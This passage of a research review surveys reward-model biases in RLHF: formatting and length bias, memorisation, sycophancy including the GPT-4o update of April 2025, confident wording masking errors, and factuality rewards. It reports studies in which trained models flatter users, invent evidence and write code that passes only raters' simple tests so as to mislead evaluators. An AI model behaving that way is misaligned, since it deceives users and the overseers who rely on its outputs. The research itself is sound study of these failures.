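Zhang, Xiong and colleagues then tested how little data can create such a bias. They removed all answers with bold text or lists from a dataset of about 72,000 pairs and added a few pairs in which the formatted version wins. The table shows how often the resulting reward model chose the formatted version.

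| Share of added pairs | Bold text | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

In this dataset, 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs, and about 100 were enough to raise the figure for lists from 51% to 71.5%. However, the conditions were ideal for learning the bias. The two answers in each added pair differ only in formatting, so only the formatting can explain the preference. No other pair in the dataset contains that formatting, so there are no counterexamples. In an ordinary dataset, some formatted answers lose, and 500 pairs would probably have less effect.

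Policy training strengthens the formatting bias, especially when it is online, with the reward model scoring new answers from the current policy as training proceeds. In one comparison, offline DPO trained on the best and worst of five answers per prompt, all drawn from the starting policy. Online DPO split the same prompts into three batches and drew new answers from the updated policy for each batch. After one batch of 20,000 prompts, the online policy used about as much bold text and as many lists as the offline policy did after 60,000, and it then added more. PPO, which is also online, produced more formatting than offline DPO too. When the starting policy rarely uses bold text, the reward model has few chances to reward it. Those chances increase in online training as the policy uses bold text more often, but offline training never includes the later answers.

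Removing every pair with formatted answers from the training data brought a reward model close to neutral on formatting, but it discarded 57% of the pairs, and accuracy on the harder chat questions in RewardBench fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. A reward model with two outputs did better. The sum of the outputs predicts the rater's choice, and an additional loss reduces the first output's correlation with the amount of formatting while increasing the second's. The method keeps the first output and discards the second. The preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, and accuracy on the harder chat questions was 72.8%.

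Zhang, Xiong and colleagues treat 50% as the mark of an unbiased scorer because the two versions have the same content, but it may not be the right target. A list can make steps easier to follow. The people in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues chose structured answers about as often as the reward models did, and most raters in Community Alignment preferred lists to paragraphs. Forcing the preference down to 50% would remove a real benefit along with the bias. Comparing the scorer with people on the same pairs, separately for instructions and arguments, would give a better target.

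### Newer reward models and a correction after training

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some newer reward models err in the opposite direction, favoring shorter answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. For each school mathematics problem in a set, they compared a wrong solution (on average 184 words) with a correct one of similar length (171 words) and with a wordier version of the same correct solution (477 words). A reward model without a length bias should pick the correct solution equally often in both comparisons.

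None of the five reward models did. The oldest, based on a small language model called DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the solutions had similar lengths, but did well when the correct one was wordy. Several newer models did worse when the correct solution was wordy, sometimes preferring a short wrong solution to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to reduce the preference for long answers, which led the models to penalize length so much that it could outweigh correctness.

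The team's correction needs no retraining. A reward model turns an answer into a list of numbers, h, from which the last layer computes the score. The researchers average h over wordy correct solutions, subtract the average over concise ones and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that represents wordiness. They then replace h with

h′ = h − α (p · h) p

where p · h measures how far h points in that direction and α sets the strength. At α = 1, nothing in that direction remains, so it can neither raise nor lower the score. The same operation can therefore correct a preference for length in one model and a penalty on it in another.

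It narrowed the gap between concise and wordy solutions without reducing accuracy, though average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. In another test, the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to each prompt. On AlpacaEval questions, the average strength of the correlation between length and score among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. On new mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

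Tests for length bias are more reliable when they compare answers to the same prompt, because reward scores have no common zero point across prompts. A correlation between length and score over mixed prompts can reflect which questions call for long answers. One of the newer models had a positive correlation of 0.27 across all of RewardBench 2, but that figure alone doesn't show that the model prefers long answers.

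Fein and colleagues looked for four other biases with the same models:

| Bias | What they found | Did removing a direction help? |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average | Yes |
| Position | Where the correct option stood in a list changed results by 2% to 28% | For three of the five models |
| Agreement with the user | When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it 24% to 63% of the time | No |
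| Writing style of particular language models | Weak correlations with the score, around 0.1 on average and 0.2 to 0.4 for some styles | Not tested in the same way |

To test agreement, the team used only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without the user's suggestion, so an inability to identify the right answer can't explain the errors. Removing the direction associated with agreement made the models favour both wrong and correct suggestions less, so they apparently use much the same signal for both.

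The correction needs care even for uncertainty, because some of what it removes is useful information about how sure the model should be. The researchers labeled answers as low, medium or high confidence and measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether it could identify the correct answer. At full strength, the correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model and lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. At half strength, it left the second model's correlation unchanged.

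### What reward models memorise

The sensitivity to writing style suggests that a reward model may learn which model wrote an answer as well as how good it is. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied this with PRISM, whose answers come from 21 models, and Community Alignment, whose answers come from one. They trained 25 copies of a 1-billion-parameter reward model on different random subsets of each dataset, so that each pair of answers was in the training data for 20 copies and absent for 5.

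For each pair, they compared the average probability that the two groups of copies gave to the rater's choice. If copies trained on the pair gave that choice 90% and the others gave it 60%, the pair's *counterfactual memorisation* is 0.3. A high value means that the reward model can fit the choice but can't predict it from what it learned from other pairs. The researchers then measured features of the answers, from politeness to sentence complexity, and estimated which were associated with high or low values.

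In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which models wrote the answers. The reward models gave higher scores to text in the style of certain models, and when a normally weaker model won, they could fit the choice only by memorising it. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a shortcut. It may be less arbitrary than that suggests, because people also tended to prefer the favoured models, and a better model writes better answers on average. It becomes a problem when a policy can copy the favoured style without the quality, or when a new model writes well in an unfamiliar style.

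In Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on unseen choices by raters with at most a secondary education. These raters didn't differ noticeably from the others in their English or topics. Almost all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment meant to bring in people with less education, so the researchers suspect that the reward models memorised something particular to that round. The data can't separate the effect of recruitment from a real difference in these raters' preferences.

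The reward models also memorised easy pairs more than close ones. In PRISM, raters scored each answer, and training on a pair improved the models' fit to it much more when the gap between its two scores was widest. On unseen pairs, a wide gap made little difference. Ideally, a reward model would judge easy pairs by a general rule and memorise only the close ones. The Bradley–Terry loss partly encourages the opposite, because it keeps falling as the model moves its scores further apart on pairs it already ranks correctly.

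These findings are all correlations, and the estimates for single pairs are noisy because only five copies of the model were trained without each pair. A smaller version of the experiment with a larger model gave similar results. In both datasets, the reward models predicted raters' choices well on unseen pairs when raters preferred the longer or more complex answer, but had to memorise the exceptions. The most memorised pairs in PRISM often had very short winning answers, some only one word long. On a new question for which one word is the best answer, such a reward model is likely to choose a longer answer instead.

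## Confident tone, agreement and the impression of usefulness

A reward can favour agreement with the user just as it can favour length. A model trained on such a reward may tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call *sycophancy*. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too sycophantic.

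### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first post about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

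OpenAI trains such updates on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers these votes useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes that they sometimes favour agreeable answers, and that the update's changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check.

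A small change in weights could be enough to make a policy favor flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 below a plain one, while users' votes score it 1.5 above. If the votes make up 20% of the total reward and the primary signal 80%, the flattering answer scores 0.1 lower overall (0.3 − 0.4). If the votes make up 30%, it scores 0.1 higher (0.45 − 0.35). For a policy that initially gives both answers equally often, with a drift penalty of β = 0.05, Zhao's formula implies that the ideal trained policy gives the plain answer about seven times as often as the flattering one in the first case, and the reverse in the second. These numbers are only illustrative, because OpenAI's posts give no weights.

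Unlike a rater comparing two answers, a user who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up never sees the frank alternative. The user is also the person being flattered, whereas a paid rater usually judges answers to someone else's question. Users vote only when they feel like it, so the votes may come mostly from people who were delighted or annoyed. Because of these differences, the GPT-4o update is not direct evidence about reward models trained on preference pairs. OpenAI's posts don't say where the primary signal came from, but if it came from such a reward model, raters' choices were limiting sycophancy.

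OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. Neither post reports a test that removed one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the InstructGPT paper, thinks it is risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because people don't understand all the ways it can go wrong. His comment is reproduced in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*.

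Several checks before the launch failed to stop the update. Automatic tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. A small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. That test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it relied on much the same judgments as the new reward signal, and an update trained to earn thumbs-up ratings would probably do well on it.

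OpenAI went ahead with the launch because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It now plans to test for sycophancy before each launch, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even if users like the model, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### How much raters reward agreement

Researchers had suspected for years that human feedback encourages sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. The assistants were more positive about an argument or a poem when the user claimed to like it. When the user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell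 by up to 27%.

To find out whether raters had encouraged this, the team took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then predicted the raters' choices from all 23 features, estimating the effect of each with the others held constant. Movva and colleagues, by contrast, tested one feature at a time. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of unseen choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

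Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of raters' choices, though not always the best. It ranked high partly because it combines two features, one for beliefs the user states and one for beliefs the user implies. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. No feature changed the chance that a rater would choose an answer by more than about 6 percentage points, so agreement usually decides the choice only between answers that are otherwise close.

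Sharma and colleagues also compared well-written answers that confirmed a user's mistaken belief with answers that corrected it. Raters and reward models tended to prefer the correction, but both chose the convincing false answer in a "non-negligible fraction" of cases. When the team optimised answers against the reward model used to train Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

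One experiment suggests that a reward model could identify truthful answers better than its ordinary scores implied. The researchers drew several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. They then repeated this with a request for truthful answers added to the reward model's input. The selected answers were truthful more often, even though the reward model's training had not changed.

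Agreement is often the right response, as when a user says that Paris is the capital of France. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) therefore count agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim calls for correction, qualification or resistance. They had an LLM judge grade the validity of users' claims in three preference datasets and how far each answer agreed with them, from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). In a check on 299 examples, the judge matched the majority of human graders 92% of the time.

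The table shows how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival, minus how often it was less agreeable, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
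| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs, less agreeable in 24.9% and equally agreeable in the rest. Much of the preference also comes from responses to valid claims, where agreement is appropriate. These results weaken the simple theory that raters teach models to flatter, at least for HH-RLHF and Community Alignment.

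Chatbot Arena voters, by contrast, favoured agreement most strongly when the user was wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter. Their preference for agreement rose from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high. Of the three datasets, this one is the most similar to ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the voters are users judging answers to their own questions. The result therefore fits OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update. The 23.4 figure may be imprecise, though, because the analysis includes any category with more than 100 examples.

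If most claims in a dataset are valid, agreeing with them is usually appropriate, but a reward model may learn to score agreement more highly in general. It can learn to reward length in the same way when longer answers are usually more complete. Fein and colleagues found that recent reward models often favoured a wrong answer when the user suggested it.

Giving a trained model personal information about the user can make it more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with and without a profile of the user placed just before the question. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. OpenAI had also seen ChatGPT's memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect.

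### Confident wording and factual errors

Users can tell when an answer agrees with them, but they may not notice when it is wrong. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used a regression to estimate how much each of ten kinds of error lowered raters' grades for overall quality. One group of raters marked the errors in 900 answers, which were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions, and a separate group graded the answers from 1 to 5.

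Refusing a reasonable request lowered raters' grades most. Factual errors and misstatements of the supplied text lowered them much less. This smaller effect may partly reflect missed errors, not just tolerance of false statements, because an error can't lower a rater's grade if the rater never notices it. Raters also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), and unreliable marking makes the estimated effect of an error smaller than its real effect.

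The team's next experiment tested whether a confident tone makes errors harder to notice. The team gave the models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively and persuasively or in a cautious, uncertain way. Raters then checked the answers for errors, and the three researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

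| Instruction to the model | Raters | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters found errors in the confident answers less than a tenth as often as the researchers did, and in the cautious answers more than half as often. By the raters' figures, the confident answers were the most accurate and the cautious ones the least, which is the wrong order. Difficult vocabulary had no such effect on raters.

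The researchers' figures are rough. Their 300 answers were spread over five instructions, so each percentage is based on about 60 answers. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and cautious answers tended to be shorter, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. But these problems can hardly explain why raters missed so many errors in the confident answers.

Confident answers also received higher overall grades, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality, though this may be because better answers sound more confident. If a reward model learns from such grades, the policy can raise its score by removing a "probably" but gains little by correcting an error that raters overlook. Fein and colleagues saw part of this effect directly when they added an expression of doubt to correct answers, which made reward models less likely to choose them.

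Hosking and colleagues also looked for the effect in trained models. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers raters graded equally highly. The models differed in many other ways, so the researchers call this preliminary evidence. Cohere's Command 52B got good grades with a less assertive tone, which suggests that answers can be good without sounding so confident.

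### When approval rises without correctness

The models in Hosking's experiment sounded confident because they were instructed to. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary reward training can make wrong answers more convincing without such an instruction. They used tasks with known correct answers so they could check whether the answers raters approved were right.

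In the reading task, a model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The team trained a policy against each of two reward models, one trained on general votes from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgments of similar arguments. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, but there were too few human judgments to train a reward model. The researchers instead gave a reward of 1 if the program passed the problem's two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

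The raters were 35 experienced English readers and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew Python. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments. They didn't know whether an answer came from the policy before or after training.

| | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
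|---|---|---|---|
| Change in raters' approval, in points | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Raters' judgments that were wrong, before / after | 40.8% / 48.2% | 42.9% / 58.5% | 31.3% / 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters approved, before / after | 46.7% / 70.2% | 41.0% / 65.1% | 29.6% / 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. The last row includes only questions that the policy answered wrongly both before and after training, so a different mix of right and wrong answers can't explain the increase. When raters judged answers from the policy trained with the task-specific reward, they were less accurate than random guessing.

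The raters hadn't become careless. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading policy and spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds, compared with 540 for those written before).

The answers themselves changed during training. Before training, arguments for a wrong option were often inconsistent, and sometimes began by supporting one option and ended by supporting the other. After training, they supported one option throughout. The policy invented evidence both before and after training, but the later evidence looked more convincing. In one case, the policy backed a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented statistics, and a rater gave those statistics as a reason to agree.

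After training, the programs were harder to read and made fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters look for first. One program passed every test a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests for that problem. The corresponding program from before training passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear structure made the error easy for a rater to find.

The programming result is weaker evidence about learned preferences than the reading results, because it involved no reward model. It shows what a policy learns when its answers are checked only as superficially as a hurried person would check them. The models were also small, with 7 billion parameters, so the effect may differ in size in current systems. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies on actual correctness. Those policies gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often.

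### What helps raters find errors

Raters do penalise errors they can see. To check their attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes replaced an answer with one written for a different prompt. Raters graded the misplaced answer lower more than 97% of the time. However, they also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither depends on the question asked. A bad overall impression apparently affected their judgment of particular errors, just as a confident tone did.

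Asking raters to look for errors before they grade an answer has some effect. In the same study, grades were more closely related to the errors when raters had just checked for them. This may be partly because raters were trying to be consistent with the errors they had already marked. Checking first also doesn't help with errors that raters miss during the check.

Access to sources is of limited use to raters who don't have time to consult them. Hosking and colleagues told their raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the raters missed most of the factual errors. They earned £0.60 per pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour, so they probably spent less than three minutes reading each pair and checking both answers for seven or more kinds of error. Wen's raters had the passage in front of them, but three minutes is a short time to find the relevant lines in 5,000 tokens.

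The correct answers in Wen's reading task came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. This suggests that time and several independent opinions matter a lot for accuracy, though these people answered the questions themselves, without seeing a policy's argument for the wrong option.

Expertise and payment alone did not prevent errors in the programming task. The students could run the programs, write their own tests and earn up to $9 for a correct judgment, yet they misjudged 31.3% of the programs the model wrote before reward training and 45.7% of those it wrote afterward. Wen and colleagues didn't vary time or expertise, so their experiment can't show how much either would help.

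### Useful on reading and useful after acting

A rater who has only read an answer has to predict how useful it will be in practice, and the answer itself can influence that prediction. An answer that wrongly says passports take two weeks to arrive looks useful until someone relies on it and their passport arrives too late.

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose collecting feedback after the rater has learned what happened. Waiting for real consequences is slow and can be harmful, so they use a language model to simulate them.

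The difference between the two kinds of feedback is in whose probabilities they use:

- value on reading = average of U(s), using the user's beliefs about s after reading the answer
- value in hindsight = average of U(s), using the simulator's probabilities for s

Here s is the true state of the world and U(s) is how well the user's decision turns out in that state. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and buying one is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. If a particular set has a 20% chance of being 8K, the purchase is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. A chatbot that falsely assures the shopper that the set is 8K can raise their belief to 95%, so the purchase seems to be worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The simulator still gives −0.6, because its estimate doesn't depend on what the chatbot claims. A false assurance therefore raises feedback based on the shopper's belief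 but not feedback based on the simulator. The simulator can be wrong about televisions, but the chatbot gains nothing by making the simulator's errors worse.

Liang and colleagues tested this with chatbots that help people choose products, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping version, the chatbot sees the features of three products, and the customer has to ask about them. The customer has one firm requirement and prefers a low price. A purchase that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1, buying nothing scores 0, and a suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

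Llama-3.1-70B played the customers during training, judged the chatbots and simulated the outcomes. The researchers trained some chatbots on the preferences it gave straight after a conversation, which they treat as ordinary RLHF, and others on the preferences it gave after it was told whether the purchase met the requirement. For Llama-2-7B chatbots trained with PPO, immediate feedback led to an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average true score of −0.71. Hindsight feedback led to a lower average satisfaction, 0.41, but a higher average true score, +0.18.

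Two hundred people then each shopped with one of two chatbots based on Llama-3-8B and trained with DPO. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers next learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone then rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
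| Rating straight after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average true score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings are nearly identical, so a company that collected only those would have no reason to prefer either chatbot. First ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback did not correlate significantly with how well a person's purchase turned out, but first ratings of the other chatbot did.

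Deception is unusually easy in this setting because customers can't inspect the products and have to rely on what the chatbot says. It is also unusually certain to be discovered, since a single fact then determines whether the purchase was suitable. The training feedback came from a language model instead of people. In a separate check, the model's preferences matched those of the majority of human participants in all ten scenarios tested, which is encouraging, but ten is a small sample.

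Hindsight also helps only with consequences the rater sees. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three models had them, one for $950 and one for $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot said that only the $950 model met the requirement, and the customer bought it. The racks were adjustable, so the feedback would be good, but the customer had overpaid by $180 and the purchase scored only 770/950 = 0.81. Feedback that covered all three products would have shown that the $770 model also met the requirement.

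Liang and colleagues expect more difficulty where consequences unfold over many steps. That includes much of the personal advice people had sought from GPT-4o. If a chatbot encourages someone to leave a job or end a relationship, that person may not know for years whether the advice was good. A simulator would have to predict how the person's life would go both if they followed the advice and if they didn't.

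## Rewarding factual accuracy alone

Raters miss many factual errors, especially in confident answers. One alternative is to reward the policy for claims that a program, rather than a rater, can confirm. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta tried this in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2026, first released in August 2025). They rewarded one policy for factual precision only, and others for precision together with detail, relevance or both. Comparing these policies shows what a reward for accuracy alone leaves out.

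### How a program checks an answer

Meta's reward depends on VeriScore, a checking program that Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) introduced in *VERISCORE*. A language model extracts from each sentence of the answer the claims that evidence could confirm or refute, skipping advice, opinions and fiction. Its input includes up to three sentences before and one after, so that it can replace "he" with a name. The program then searches Google for each claim and collects up to ten results, and a language model checks whether they support every part of the claim. The claim that Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in California in 1993 fails if the results confirm the founder and the place but not the year.

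Two older programs, FActScore and SAFE, try to split everything in an answer into the smallest possible facts, which can inflate the number of facts counted. SAFE extracted four overlapping claims from one remark about Longwood House, starting with the claim that it is a place. Elsewhere it extracted "3.2 is a number". Three raters compared SAFE's claim lists with VeriScore's and preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time.

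A claim that VeriScore marks as unsupported may still be true. When Song and colleagues had raters compare 320 claims with the search results, the results supported 176, contradicted 9 and were inconclusive for 135. Because contradictions were rare, the program puts contradicted and inconclusive claims in a single unsupported category. A reward based on VeriScore therefore penalises a true but poorly documented claim as heavily as a fabricated one.

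The method also needs text that makes factual claims. GPT-4's continuations of non-fiction books contained 2.31 verifiable claims per sentence, but its short stories contained 0.03, so a reward for supported claims would have almost nothing to measure in a story.

### Meta's formula

The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, too slow for scoring new answers during training. Chen and colleagues ran its steps in parallel and cut this to under five seconds. For an answer with T claims, F of them supported, their reward is

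F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · [better than the reference answer]

The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator so that an answer without claims doesn't cause a division by zero. The second term rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each further claim count for less. The bracket is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weight λ sets how much the detail term counts, and μ sets how much the judge's verdict counts. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

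Take a short answer with ten claims, all supported, and a long one with 50 claims, 40 of them supported.

| | Short answer (10 of 10) | Long answer (40 of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| F / (T + 1) | 0.909 | 0.784 |
| log(1 + F) | 2.398 | 3.714 |
| First two terms, λ = 0.01 | 0.933 | 0.821 |
| First two terms, λ = 0.1 | 1.149 | 1.156 |

The short answer scores much higher when λ = 0.01, but the long one scores slightly higher when λ = 0.1. The order changes at a λ of about 0.095. Chen and colleagues set μ to 0.1, so the judge's verdict counts about as much as ten points of precision. At λ = 0.01, the short answer would score higher even if the judge favoured only the long one.

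### What each term did to the answers

The team started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model. They first trained it to write out its reasoning before answering, using the most precise of ten sampled answers to each of about 3,000 questions. They then trained it with rewards on about 4,000 more questions, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). This algorithm samples several answers to each question, four in this case, and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

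The table gives averages over six sets of factual questions. For the win rate, GPT-4o compared each policy's answers with those of the original model.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
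| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone more than halved the number of unsupported claims, but GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers more often than not. Adding a reward for detail raised precision further and lowered the trained model's win rate to 36.9%. When Chen and colleagues read the answers, they found many general statements that were true but had little to do with the question.

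An early experiment produced an extreme case. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the policy replied that he is an immigration attorney and that details about his work weren't readily available. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A claim checker would rate this answer highly on precision and detail, but someone who wanted to know about Wildes would learn only his profession.

Adding the relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4% and lowered precision by only 1.6 points compared with the precision-only policy. Chen and colleagues chose this version as their main model. Even with the relevance term, the win rate fell below 50% again when the reward for detail was strong (λ = 0.1), although the policy wrote 88% more supported claims than the original model.

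The win rates show only GPT-4o's preferences, since no people compared these answers. The policy with 38.3 supported claims did worst even though LLM judges tend to reward additional content, as the length experiments showed. Something else about its answers must have counted against them, probably irrelevance.

One pair of answers shows the gain from training. Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model named a founder, gave a figure for yearly emergency visits and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as one of the hospital's psychiatrists. The trained model left all of this out. It added the street address, but also safe remarks, such as that the hospital is easy for many people to reach.

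The more precise answers were also not the preferred ones in a comparison of two models that Meta hadn't trained. QwQ 32B, which reasons at length before it answers, had a precision of 38.3%, against 51.4% for Qwen 2.5, its counterpart that doesn't. GPT-4o still preferred QwQ's answers 68.0% of the time. QwQ's answers contained more supported claims (27.3 against 21.9), so the greater detail may have outweighed the additional errors.

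Chen and colleagues also trained a policy with DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer was the more precise one. They used only pairs whose lengths differed by at most about 10%, because otherwise the policy could have learned to write less. Matching the lengths kept the answers detailed, and the policy reached a precision of 67.8%, close to the main model's. But its answers became less helpful and won only 37.8% of comparisons.

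### Why precision alone did not shorten the answers

An answer with one true fact has the same perfect precision as an answer with fifty, and it is much easier to produce. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that rewarding precision leads to shorter, less detailed answers. When they rewarded precision alone, however, the average number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 30.0. Total claims fell from about 46 to 40, but only because there were fewer unsupported ones. The model averaged 17.5 supported claims when reward training began, so that stage added 12.5.

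The 1 in the denominator is part of the explanation. Under plain precision, F/T, one claim that is certain to be true already earns the maximum of 1. Under F/(T + 1), it earns only 0.5, while ten such claims earn 0.909 and thirty earn 0.968.

Now add one more claim, with a chance p that the checker will support it. The expected score becomes (F + p)/(T + 2). This is higher than F/(T + 1) exactly when

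p > F / (T + 1)

Adding a claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of support is higher than the answer's current score, F/(T + 1), and removing a claim does so when its chance is below that threshold. The threshold is about 50% for an answer with the original model's average counts and 73% for one with the trained policy's. Even the perfect ten-claim answer would have a higher expected score with an eleventh claim that has a 95% chance of support.

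The formula therefore rewards a policy for replacing doubtful claims with safe ones, even if the safe claims don't answer the question. General facts are usually the safest. Writing that immigration lawyers handle visa cases is less risky than giving the year Wildes won a particular case. The formula thus explains both the extra claims and their drift away from the question.

The incentive to add claims is weak once an answer is long. At equal precision, cutting an answer from 50 claims to 10 lowers the first term by only about 7%. If each added claim had noticeably lowered accuracy, shorter answers would still have scored higher. In this experiment they didn't, probably because the policy could add plenty of claims with little risk of error.

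### When every claim must be correct

A stricter reward did shorten answers. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a long answer 1 point if the reference material supported all its claims and 0 otherwise. They subtracted up to 0.2 for thin content and another 0.2 for formatting errors. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses a similar all-or-nothing reward as a baseline and describes it as a sparse but robust signal that penalises any factual inconsistency.

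Suppose each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported. An answer with five claims then passes 77% of the time, and one with twenty claims passes 36% of the time. Even if the short answer always receives the full penalty for thin content and the long one receives none, the short answer's expected reward is 0.57 and the long one's is 0.36, so the penalty is much too small to make up for the risk of adding more claims.

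The team trained two models this way, Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. The table shows averages for Qwen3-4B before and after training. Multiplying the number of claims by the share that were correct gives the last two columns.

| Questions | Claims per answer | Share correct | Correct claims per answer | Incorrect claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (FActScore) | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
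| Broad factual topics (LongFact) | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| Questions about a supplied text (Facts Grounding) | 8.5 → 4.2 | 83.6% → 93.1% | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |

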